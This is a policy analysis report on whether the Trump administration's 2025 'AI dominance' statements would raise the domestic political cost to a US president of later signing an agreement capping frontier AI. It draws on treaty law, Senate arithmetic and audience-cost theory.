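# American "AI dominance" language of 2025 and the domestic cost of a later agreement to limit frontier AI

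## The 2025 announcements and the question they raise

In 2025 the United States government made supremacy in artificial intelligence (AI) an official goal, through three announcements early in Donald Trump's second term. On 21 January Trump hosted the launch of Stargate at the White House. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), this new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres and other infrastructure for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 23 January Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. The administration published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July. It set out a programme of deregulation, construction and diplomacy, which it called a "roadmap to win the race".

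Congress put none of the 2025 announcements into law. Stargate is a private venture, and an executive order is a president's instruction to his own branch of government, which a later president can cancel with another order. Trump had just revoked Executive Order 14110, the AI safety order of October 2023, in this way, and his January order then told agencies to undo any steps taken under it that conflicted with the new policy. So no 2025 law stops a president from signing an agreement to limit AI. If the announcements constrain a president, they do so politically, because people heard a promise and may hold him or her to it.

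In this report, "dominance language" means official American statements from 2025 that make supremacy in AI, or victory in a race for it, a policy goal. The question is whether this language increases the political damage at home to a president who later signs an agreement capping the most advanced AI.

### What a cap would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the frontier moves as developers build better ones. A cap is an agreed upper limit on that development. In the simplest case, two governments would limit the computing power that any company under their jurisdiction could use to train one system.

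A cap could limit things other than computing power. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes other limits that two of the leading American developers put forward on 30 November 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it will limit its pace by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a system's intelligence may exceed that of humans, with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. A limit on capability would be harder to write down than one on computing power, because negotiators would first have to agree on how to measure intelligence.

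As of early December 2026, no cap exists between the United States and China or among any wider group of countries. In September the two governments agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's preferred name for AI since that month. The specialists interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, thought the talks might produce a way to notify the other side of dangerous incidents, but they did not expect the two powers to discuss comprehensive governance of AI.

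Then, on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of the guardrails and no timetable for negotiating them. According to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two men also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked among the trip's major achievements. That rule covers only how AI is used, so a government could keep it while its companies trained larger and larger systems. Even rules about use are hard to make binding. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, for example, discusses a recent setback to negotiations on a treaty covering lethal autonomous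 weapons.

### Who can make a president pay

Domestic cost is whatever a president loses at home by signing. Four groups can impose it.

If Trump signed a cap, voters could give him lower approval ratings and vote against his party at the next election. The Constitution bars him from being elected again, so any election losses would fall on other Republicans.

Members of Congress can reject an agreement, delay it, attach conditions, or refuse the laws and money needed to carry it out, though some would be more likely to welcome it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November 2026 that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported.

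Politicians in a president's own party have other ways to oppose him, such as backing a rival, resigning publicly from his cabinet or declining to defend him on television. Trump's cabinet already disagrees about China. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling it American chips, while Bessent has taken a harder line.

Organised business can lobby, fund opponents and warn of lost investment, but some companies may not fight a cap. OpenAI, for which Stargate is building, is now one of the two companies asking for limits, despite the sums that Stargate's backers planned to spend. Business Standard reports that OpenAI wants industry-wide standards so that a company that takes longer to test and secure its systems does not lose ground to a faster competitor. Such a company might prefer a cap that bound everyone to limiting itself alone.

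Some of these people would dislike a cap whatever a president had said beforehand. A voter who thinks any limit is a gift to China, for example, will object to the agreement on its merits. This report is concerned with the extra support a president would lose because of the 2025 speeches. Political scientists call this an audience cost: the support a leader loses at home for making a public commitment and then not keeping it, apart from what people think of the policy itself.

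Suppose, for illustration, that 50 per cent of voters would approve of a president who signed a cap without ever having promised anything about AI, and that 42 per cent would approve if the same president had first promised dominance. The audience cost is the difference of eight percentage points. A poll taken after the signing would not by itself show whether dominance language had hurt the president. Low approval could come from voters who would have withheld it even without a promise, and a popular agreement can leave a president better off despite the audience cost.

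The public would also have to see a cap on AI as a broken promise before punishing leaders for agreeing to it. If the cap froze an American lead, many people might see it as another way to stay dominant. No published study appears to have compared public reactions to a cap on AI with and without an earlier promise of dominance.

The leader's identity may matter as much as the promise. The same agreement may look like a shrewd bargain if the leader who negotiates it is known to favour confrontation with a rival (a hawk), and like a surrender if the leader is known to favour cooperation (a dove).

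### The legal routes to an agreement

The form of an agreement decides who gets to vote on it. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for the research service of Congress, divides American commitments to other countries into treaties, executive agreements and non-binding instruments. Executive agreements come in several kinds, and two of them could plausibly carry a cap. (Another kind rests on an existing treaty, and there is no AI treaty for it to rest on.)

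| Form | What Congress must do | Force in international law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate must consent | Binding | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both chambers must authorise it by law, before or after signing | Binding | SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive nuclear arms, 1972 |
| Sole executive agreement | Nothing, where the president's own constitutional powers cover the subject | Binding | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 |
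| Political understanding | Nothing | None | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to get approved. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must support it and 34 can block it. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, and the count on 4 November in The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) gave them and their allies 54 seats to the Republicans' 44, with two races still open. Once the new Congress meets in January 2027, a treaty would therefore need between 11 and 13 Republican votes, roughly a quarter of the Republicans in the chamber, even if every Democrat supported it. It would need 20 in the outgoing Senate, which Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) puts at 53 to 47 in the Republicans' favour. The election has made a treaty more plausible, but Republicans will still have enough seats to block one on their own.

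Senators can also demand more from a president without voting no. They may attach conditions to their consent, and Mulligan notes that a president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. They may also ask for things outside the treaty, such as money for a weapons programme. An arms control agreement's ratification premium is the set of concessions a president makes on other matters to get it approved.

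More than 90 per cent of America's international agreements have been executive agreements rather than treaties, according to estimates that Mulligan cites. Treaties remain customary in some fields, including arms control. The SALT I Interim Agreement was an exception, a five-year stopgap while the two sides negotiated something permanent, but both chambers of Congress still approved it through legislation. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. Title 22 of the U.S. Code similarly forbids the government to use any Act of Congress to accept such limits, unless it does so by treaty or Congress passes further legislation to authorise them.

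It is unclear whether a cap on frontier AI falls under that rule. The text covers "the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States", and a general-purpose model that a private company trains in a Texas data centre is not obviously either. A president relying on his constitutional powers alone could also argue that the ban applies only to action under an Act of Congress. But OpenAI and its partners advertised Stargate as "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America", and a senator who wanted to force a vote could quote that line to the White House. This is one way the language of 2025 might make a cap politically harder to adopt without changing any voter's mind. The more officials and companies describe AI as an instrument of national power, the easier it becomes to argue that a limit on it is arms control and needs the approval of Congress.

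Judges would probably not decide whether a cap on frontier AI should be a treaty. Mulligan recounts that when opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have been one, a federal appeals court held that the choice of form was a political question outside its competence. The State Department lists eight factors for making the choice, including past practice, the preference of Congress and the extent to which the agreement involves risks for the whole nation. For a cap, at least past practice and national risk would favour a treaty submitted to the Senate.

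A political understanding needs no vote. The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI is an extreme case because, according to VOA, it appears in no written statement from the talks. Such understandings are harder to keep secret since a law took effect in September 2023 that requires the executive branch to report to Congress any non-binding instrument that could significantly affect foreign policy. The law exempts instruments that rest on military or intelligence authorities.

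An informal agreement between two presidents, however, changes no American law, so it would not by itself bind the private companies that train frontier models in the United States. To hold Google or Anthropic to a cap, the White House would need an existing statute that gave it the power, a new one, or the companies' consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay summarised in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that only legislation would secure wide compliance. An agreement that seems to bypass Congress may therefore still need Congress for enforcement, and a new law needs majorities in both chambers and, under the Senate's rules on debate, usually 60 votes there.

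### Three possible signers

How much the language costs may depend on who holds the pen.

Trump is in office until January 2029. If he agreed to limit frontier AI before then, he would have to answer any charge of inconsistency, because the dominance language is his. He is also better placed than anyone to say that a cap was what he meant by winning, and he will not need to win another election.

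A Republican successor would inherit Trump's promise, and how binding it was would depend heavily on how often he or she had repeated it. Vice President JD Vance, who stood behind Trump at the briefing on 20 November, would find it hard to disown either the race or the guardrails. A governor who had said little about AI would find that easier. Unlike Trump, either would have to consider re-election and would face Republican primary voters first.

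A Democratic successor who signed such an agreement would have broken no promise of his or her own, so the audience cost in the strict sense, a penalty for inconsistency, should be close to zero. The 2025 language could still hurt a Democrat politically. Opponents could say that America was winning until this president gave the lead away, and Republican senators might find it easier to vote against a Democrat's treaty than against one of Trump's.

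Theory supports two opposite expectations. One is that a public pledge of dominance makes it harder for a president to accept a limit, because the people who heard the pledge will punish him for doing so. The other is that the hard line makes it easier, because voters and legislators will trust a limit from a president with a record of toughness towards China but would distrust the same limit from a dove.

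## What the order, the Stargate announcement and the Action Plan say

Whether a cap would break a promise depends on which promise is meant, and the 2025 announcements contain several. Trump's order made supremacy a policy goal. Stargate was a spending plan announced by OpenAI and its Japanese partner SoftBank, and Trump added his own promises when he presented it. The Action Plan has the strongest language, but some of its passages describe the most advanced systems as a danger.

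| Text | Who speaks | Promise | Rival, measure and deadline | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate announcement, 21 January | OpenAI and SoftBank | To invest in American data centres for OpenAI | No rival; $500 billion; four years | Spending far less, or building elsewhere |
| Trump's remarks at the launch, 21 January | Trump, to reporters | To keep AI investment in the United States and create jobs | China and unnamed "others"; over 100,000 jobs; "almost immediately" | Investment going to China, or jobs failing to appear |
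| Order 14179, 23 January | Trump, as president | To "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI | No rival; no measure; no deadline except for writing the plan | An act that plainly gave up the American lead |
| Action Plan, 23 July | Trump in the preamble, three advisers in the rest | To win the race and have the world's most powerful AI systems | "Global competitors" in the preamble, China in later chapters; the size of a country's "AI ecosystem"; no deadline | Another country's systems overtaking American ones |

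### Order 14179

The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes up little more than a page of the Federal Register. In Section 2, a single sentence, Trump made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 3 defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to an existing statute, but the order does not define "dominance".

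Dominance could mean having the best model, the most computing power, the most customers around the world or the best-equipped army. A cap could shrink the American advantage on one of these without affecting the others. If critics accused a president of breaking the promise, the president could cite a measure on which the United States was still ahead, and the critics could cite another. With no agreed measure, neither side could prove the other wrong, and the outcome would probably depend on whom voters and senators trusted.

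An agreement that froze both countries where they stood would sustain American dominance but not enhance it, because the lead would not widen. Trump also made dominance a means to other ends, namely "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". A president who concluded that unlimited development threatened national security could therefore sign a cap and claim to be serving the order's purpose, though that argument might convince lawyers more than voters.

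Most of the order deals with undoing what agencies had done under Biden's safety order, 14110. It required three advisers to review those actions and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda. The only new work it commissioned was the action plan, and it did not instruct any company to build or train anything.

Under its last section, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. An AI developer that lost money because of a cap could not sue on the ground that the president had promised dominance. Officials must also carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so a statute passed by Congress to enforce a cap would prevail over it.

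A president can quickly revoke an order like this one. Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it, within hours of his inauguration. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, this fulfilled a promise in the July 2024 Republican platform, which claimed that the order "hinders AI innovation". Biden issued Order 14141 a week before he left office, to lease federal land for AI data centres and the power plants to run them. Trump revoked it in July 2025, although he also wanted more data centres and signed his own order on permits for them that month.

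A president who wanted a cap on frontier AI could quickly revoke Order 14179, or leave it in force and sign the agreement anyway. But Trump was revoking a predecessor's orders, and his party had campaigned on revoking Order 14110, so neither revocation shows the political consequences of a president reversing his own policy.

The history of Order 14141 also complicates a Democratic successor's position. In her *Statement by the Vice President on the Executive Order*, Harris said that the Biden administration was "securing our global leadership on AI". Leadership is milder than dominance, and a country can lead while accepting limits. Still, a Democrat who signed a cap could not claim that only Republicans had promised to keep America ahead.

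### What OpenAI announced and what Trump added

In the Stargate announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion, starting with $100 billion immediately, and that the result would "secure American leadership in AI". They did not mention China or an AI race. They expected benefits for America's allies, "the entire world" and "all of humanity". Two of the four initial funders, SoftBank and the United Arab Emirates investor MGX, were foreign.

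The Stargate pledge is the easiest of the 2025 pledges to check because it includes a sum and a period, but it is a spending target. A limit on the computing power used to train one system would not ban new data centres. OpenAI planned to use the extra computing power both to train models and to deliver products to customers, and a cap on training would not restrict the second use. The cap could still weaken the business case, because investors might pay for fewer chips if no company could use them all to train one larger model.

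Trump went further than the companies. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he put the investment at "$500 billion at least". OpenAI and SoftBank had predicted hundreds of thousands of jobs without giving a date, whereas Trump promised over 100,000 "almost immediately". He also mentioned China, which the companies had not. "China is a competitor, and others are competitors", he said, explaining that he wanted to keep the technology in the United States. He later claimed that the money would normally have gone abroad, "in particular, China". He offered to help the companies generate their own electricity by using emergency declarations.

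These are promises about where AI would be built and who would get the work. When he introduced the project, Trump did not claim that American systems would be better than Chinese ones. A cap that let construction in Texas continue would break none of his promises from that day. But if a cap led Stargate's backers to cancel sites, his opponents could attack him over lost jobs without mentioning China.

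Trump would also find Stargate hard to disown. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told him, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won", and set a target of investing the full $500 billion during Trump's term.

The businessmen talked more about frontier AI than the president did. Son predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, would come "very, very soon". He added that AGI was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems people had never expected to solve. Altman said he was thrilled that AGI would "get built here". A cap on capability would conflict with these hopes, but neither man had made a promise for the government.

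The public may have heard something different again. Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) presented Stargate as part of a race between the United States and China, an aim that appears nowhere in the companies' announcement. An audience cost depends on the promise people remember, and more people see headlines than read company announcements. Many may not remember any promise at all. When Trump took questions at the launch, the first was about his pardons for the rioters of 6 January 2021, and reporters soon moved on to the Los Angeles fires, TikTok, tariffs and Ukraine.

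### The Action Plan

Three of Trump's advisers signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio. Rubio was also secretary of state but signed as national security adviser, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In a statement on its own page at the front of the administration's July plan, Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is a harder standard to meet than the one in the January order, because the United States could be well ahead of China and still face a challenge from it. The word "achieve" also implies that the country did not yet have dominance, although in January Trump had wanted to sustain it. Probably nobody intended the difference, but it suggests that the administration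 used the word "dominance" loosely.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compared the AI contest to the space race. They wrote that America had won that race and that it was "imperative" to win this one too. As most Americans remember it, the space race ended when astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969. After that, a president could say that the country had won and spend the money on something else. The plan has no equivalent of the Moon landing. A president could therefore declare victory on the day he signed a cap on frontier AI, but his opponents could answer that the race was still on.

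Two sentences in the Action Plan come close to giving a measure of dominance. One is a prediction that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The other, which also appears in the Trump administration's shorter web version, is "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world." A cap on frontier AI could violate that sentence more plainly than any other in the 2025 texts, because it concerns the systems themselves and outsiders can roughly check it by comparing test results.

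Officials were blunter when they launched the plan. Trump declared that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", and the White House then posted his words online. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page similarly says that under Trump "our Nation will win". According to VOV World, the international service of Vietnam's state radio, he also announced a policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Axios' *Trump on AI* (2025) used "whatever it takes" in its headline.

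Fox News reported that Kratsios told reporters winning the race was "non-negotiable", and Rubio used the same word in the White House's announcement of the plan. Read literally, Rubio's statement rules out defeat but still allows negotiations, because a government can negotiate limits under which it expects to stay ahead. The quotation would still be awkward, because secretaries of state usually defend treaties before the Senate, and if Rubio still held the office he would have to explain what he had meant.

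The plan has even less legal force than the order. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, describes it as "nonbinding policy goals". The plan consists mostly of recommendations to federal agencies, and a president could drop those recommendations without revoking anything.

### Passages that leave room for limits

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio objected to regulation they considered onerous, quoting Vance's warning that such restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. They also wrote that AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". A president who changed his mind could argue that the early stage was over, though the phrase alone would be weak support for that argument.

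The Action Plan offers firmer support in its chapter on testing frontier models. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, test these systems in partnership with their developers. Another chapter acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

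The plan attaches no consequence to a bad test result, so a developer whose model proved dangerous would not have to delay it or stop training a larger one. The tests could still supply some of the measurements that negotiators would need for a limit on capability. The chapter also contains the beginnings of an argument for a mutual limit. The advisers reasoned that because America leads, the risks in its models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have later. If that is right, the United States has a reason to want Chinese development restrained, and China is unlikely to accept restraint without getting something in return.

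On biosecurity, the Action Plan goes beyond testing. It warns that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens, and it recommends requiring every institution that receives federal research money to get its synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It recommends that the government enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and work with allies so that other countries adopt similar measures. The administration was therefore willing to combine binding rules with international coordination when AI made a catastrophe more likely. However, these rules would apply to laboratories and their suppliers, and would not restrict what AI developers could train.

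The passages on export controls propose limiting computing power, but only for rivals. They call for denying advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries, a policy the administration has since relaxed for some sales to China. Under an equal ceiling, Washington would have to accept a limit on itself too. The plan also recommends exploring features that verify a chip's location, to make sure that chips are not in "countries of concern". Inspectors checking a cap would want the same information, but they would need further tools to find out what the chips were training.

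The passage least favorable to any agreement is the Action Plan's discussion of international bodies. The plan says that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and elsewhere have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. It directs American diplomats to press for rules that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". For export controls, it favors arrangements among groups of willing countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

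All of this criticises large organisations. The plan neither supports nor opposes a direct agreement between Washington and Beijing, and the word "sole" leaves room even for treaty bodies. But a president would struggle to present a bargain with the Chinese Communist Party as countering authoritarian influence.

### Four agreements tested against the wording

How badly a cap would clash with these texts depends on its terms. A clash would give opponents a line to quote, but voters might not care.

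The first case is an equal ceiling of 100 units on any single training run. American developers could not make their runs any bigger, while Chinese developers could more than double theirs. The agreement would conflict with "enhance" as soon as it took effect and, as China caught up, with "sustain" and "unchallenged" as well. The president could reply that equal computing power does not mean equal capability, because developers with better training methods can get a stronger model out of the same 100 units. He could add that the United States might keep more data centres and more customers, and so the larger "AI ecosystem". But he would have to reconcile a promise of supremacy with an agreement that set the same limit for both countries, and an opponent could easily point to that limit.

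If each country agreed to halve its largest new run, to 50 units for the United States and 20 for China, the American run would still be two and a half times as big. The United States would keep the most powerful systems, and a president could say that he had written American dominance into a treaty. A critic might object that the gap had shrunk from 60 units to 30, or that nothing had been done to "enhance" the lead, but either objection would be hard to explain in a television advertisement.

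A proportional cut would require China's leaders to accept inferiority in writing. The terms that best fit the 2025 language are therefore among the hardest for China to accept, and each concession to make them more acceptable would bring them closer to an equal ceiling. If American negotiators refused to make offers they thought they could not defend at home, dominance language could prevent an agreement without any voter punishing anyone.

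A third possibility is a six-month halt to all new training runs above 50 units. The existing American system, trained with 100 units, would stay in use. Even if Chinese developers moved up from 40 units to 50, the largest American run would still be twice the size of the largest Chinese one when the halt ended. The halt would not make the United States miss a deadline, because none of the official texts sets a date for winning the race. Construction of Stargate's buildings could continue.

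Opponents would probably quote "whatever it takes", which is hard to reconcile with stopping on purpose. The president could answer with the administration's own comparison to the space race. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months, and it still put the first people on the Moon. That answer works only while the halt is short. If the two governments kept renewing it, the halt would become an equal ceiling of 50 units, and better training methods could eventually let a new Chinese model overtake the old American one.

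The last agreement is a rule on military use that leaves development alone. One example is the 2026 understanding that Bessent described after Trump's talks with Xi, under which humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. The rule would not reduce the training runs from 100 and 40 units or limit their growth. It does not conflict with Order 14179 or the Stargate announcement. The Action Plan says the armed forces must "aggressively adopt AI", so a ban on a whole class of weapons might draw complaints. But it also calls for military AI to be "secure and reliable", and a requirement for human involvement fits that aim well. A president could sign this rule without giving up anything he had promised in 2025, so a calm public reaction to it would be weak evidence that he could safely sign a cap.

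## How a public pledge could make a later limit costly

The idea that public statements can constrain a leader comes from research on military crises. Governments have reasons to exaggerate how willing they are to fight, so a rival may dismiss a threat as a bluff. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that a public threat is harder to dismiss because a leader who makes one and then backs down suffers politically at home.

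### Fearon's model

In the model, two governments want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each leader can escalate, back down or attack. If either attacks, both suffer losses from the war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the confrontation began.

Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model with an audience cost that rises at a steady rate. Suppose each leader would lose 30 units in a war. For each day the crisis has lasted, the first leader loses 2 units by backing down and the second loses only 1, because her public is more forgiving. On day 15 the first leader would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and after that he prefers war. The second leader does not reach that point until day 30. Once the first leader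 will never back down, she should, because she would still lose less that way than by fighting. If she could foresee this, she would back down on the first day.

Real leaders cannot foresee the outcome of a crisis, because neither knows how badly a war would hurt the other. In Fearon's model, each side learns about the other by watching whether it keeps escalating, and if both pass the point of no return, they may fight a war that neither wanted at the start. But the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

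Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, breaks the audience cost argument into five premises. Backing down must hurt a leader beyond the loss of the prize. That added penalty must grow as the crisis escalates, and it must be able to grow until the leader prefers war to backing down. The leader must have no other way to put pressure on the rival. And the pressure must not make conceding worse for the rival. Fearon assumed that citizens would punish a leader who backed down, and he studied the effects. His model did not explain why they would, and Slantchev notes that later theorists have found this surprisingly difficult to explain.

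### The condition for signing

Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, uses a simpler model, in which a leader whose threat has failed compares the value of going to war with the domestic reaction to backing down, and chooses whichever is better for him. A president who has promised AI dominance and is now considering a cap has a similar choice. He should sign if

B > P + A

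Here B is everything the president gains from the cap, including a lower risk of disaster and any votes it wins. P is the policy losses: the advantages the country gives up, the anger of people who would have disliked any cap, and the ratification premium. A is the audience cost, which depends on three things:

A = n × m × w

The term n is the share of the public who see a broken promise, m is the proportion of those people who withdraw their support because of it, and w is how much the president minds losing one percentage point of support.

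Suppose B is 40 and P is 30, so the cap is worth signing on its merits. If 30 per cent of voters see a broken promise and a fifth of them desert the president, he loses 6 points. If each point is worth 2 units to him, A is 12, and he does not sign. If only 20 per cent see a broken promise, A falls to 8 and he signs. He would also sign in the first case if he could not run again and cared half as much about each point, since A would then be 6. (All of these numbers are invented.)

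Republican senators, donors and cabinet members would each need their own values of n, m and w, and the president's total audience cost is the sum across all audiences. Losing the support of five senators could matter more to him than falling five points in the polls.

The 2025 language could create an audience cost for a president without changing whether he signs the cap. That cost changes the decision only when the cap is worth signing on its merits, but by less than A. After a serious AI accident, B might be 80, and a penalty of 12 for inconsistency would hardly matter. If P were 50, the president would refuse to sign even if nobody had used the word "dominance".

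Backing down from a public pledge may not hurt a leader politically. Tomz notes that scholars disagree about whether the public reacts negatively, positively or not at all, since some voters may give a leader credit for having tried. A reputation as a hawk could also offset any negative reaction.

The pledge might also help a president in the negotiation. In Fearon's model, a demanding public helps a leader because it persuades the rival to concede. An American negotiator could say that the Senate would never accept an equal ceiling after so much talk of dominance, and hold out for the proportional cut that left the United States ahead. Better terms would lower P and might offset some of A.

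A public American pledge might not influence Beijing much. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) that adversaries take little notice of public commitments. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, he studied great-power crises that ended without war and in which at least one side was a democracy. Slantchev thinks Trachtenberg's evidence that adversaries take little notice is thin, and finds this claim hard to reconcile with Trachtenberg's other claim, that leaders avoid public commitments to keep their freedom. He asks why an opponent would ignore such commitments if they limit what a leader can do.

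Slantchev's fifth premise is a bigger problem for the negotiator. A public demand for "unchallenged" American dominance makes it more embarrassing for a Chinese leader to accept less than equality. The leader may then ask for more in return, which would raise P.

All of this is hard to check against history. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco describe the conventional view that large audience costs are impossible to observe, because leaders who expected them would never back down. On that view, a president who feared a heavy penalty for agreeing to an AI cap would not sign it, and no poll would record the penalty. An outsider would see only that there was no agreement, which is also what would happen if the president thought the cap was a bad idea.

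Politicians plausibly expect voters to disapprove when a leader backs down from a public commitment. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave 47 members of the British Parliament a story about a foreign invasion. Of those who read that a prime minister had threatened to intervene and then done nothing, 59 per cent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out from the start. The groups were small (27 and 20 people), and the story concerned a military threat, so the gap is weak evidence of how large a penalty politicians would expect for limiting AI.

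### From a threat to a standing goal

The theory was meant for commitments that, unlike "global AI dominance", specify who must act, what they must do, when, and what will happen otherwise. For example, on 30 October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to withdraw their forces ten miles from the Suez Canal. They also demanded that Egypt let them occupy positions along the canal, and promised to use whatever force was necessary if it refused.

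Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders who had suffered for making an empty threat, and found hardly any. One of their explanations is that leaders seldom commit themselves clearly. They cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without specifying them. Snyder and Borghard also point out that research on audience costs generally deals with threats made during a crisis rather than public commitments made well in advance. The 2025 pledges were made well before any cap, so applying the theory to them extends it beyond the cases it was designed to explain.

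The escalation premise also fits awkwardly. In a crisis, each day of confrontation makes retreat more politically damaging. A pledge of dominance doesn't become more damaging to abandon just because time passes, and voters may forget it. Repeating the pledge could have some of the same effect as escalation. Trump was still using the language in September 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his remark from that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Each such remark gives opponents a more recent quotation to use, but it doesn't bring the country closer to a moment when the president must either win or back down.

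Vietnam is a closer parallel than Suez, because American presidents spent years promising to prevent a communist victory there. *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) examines whether those promises trapped Kennedy and Nixon. Trachtenberg argues that Kennedy's strong public rhetoric did not oblige him to save South Vietnam no matter what, and that Kennedy did not believe it did. Bronwyn Lewis argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted only a "decent interval" between the American departure and the collapse of the South Vietnamese government. The commentators mostly agree that audience costs explain little here, though Richard Betts is only "half convinced" that the two presidents were ready to accept defeat. Another commentator, Fredrik Logevall, thinks domestic politics limited Kennedy's choices but did not put him in a "straitjacket".

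Kennedy died before he could withdraw from Vietnam, so voters never had the chance to judge him for breaking a promise. Nixon's case is ambiguous. If he wanted a "decent interval" between American withdrawal and South Vietnam's defeat, he was willing to abandon the goal, but he also seems to have feared the blame for doing so openly. A president could similarly sign an equal ceiling on AI, expecting the consequences to come later. Chinese developers might need several years to catch up, and the president would be out of office by the time anyone could say that American dominance had ended.

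That delay is only one reason the breach would be hard to see. In November 1956 everyone could see that the British and French had stopped fighting and that Egypt still had the canal. A cap on training runs, by contrast, would leave the United States with the same models, data centres and customers the day after signing as the day before. Snyder and Borghard list excuses that leaders have used to escape clearer promises than this one: the rival's action was not the kind the threat covered, the rival gave up something else in return, or the situation was unique and set no precedent. The last two would suit a cap well. A president could point to Chinese concessions on inspection and say, with some justice, that no government had faced a technology like this before.

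A president could also say that circumstances had changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. A believer in audience costs would expect the public to be annoyed that the leader had spoken too soon, while Snyder and Borghard would expect relief. For AI, the new information might be a dangerous test result or an accident, and the Action Plan's own warning about "novel national security risks" would help a president present it as a reason for the change.

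Most voters would need someone to tell them that a president had broken a promise. If Trump signed a cap on AI, he would be the president most exposed to a charge of inconsistency, but he might also have the fewest people willing to make it. During the Suez crisis, the Labour opposition attacked the government for issuing its ultimatum but not for failing to carry it out, because Labour had never wanted a war. Democrats who favour limits on AI would be in much the same position. They might enjoy quoting "whatever it takes" back at Trump, but they would have little reason to demand that he keep his word. Republicans who take a hard line on China would have more reason to accuse him, but they would have to attack their own president. If a Democrat signed instead, Republicans could attack freely, but they could not accuse the signer of breaking a personal promise.

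The strongest objection comes from Snyder and Borghard, who argue that the public judges the policy itself and pays little attention to whether a leader's words and actions match. When British forces went into action at Suez in early November 1956, 44 per cent of people in a Gallup poll thought it wrong and 37 per cent approved. After the government stopped short of its aims, 53 per cent agreed with the way Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 on grounds of ill health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go, and his party won the next election with a larger majority. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

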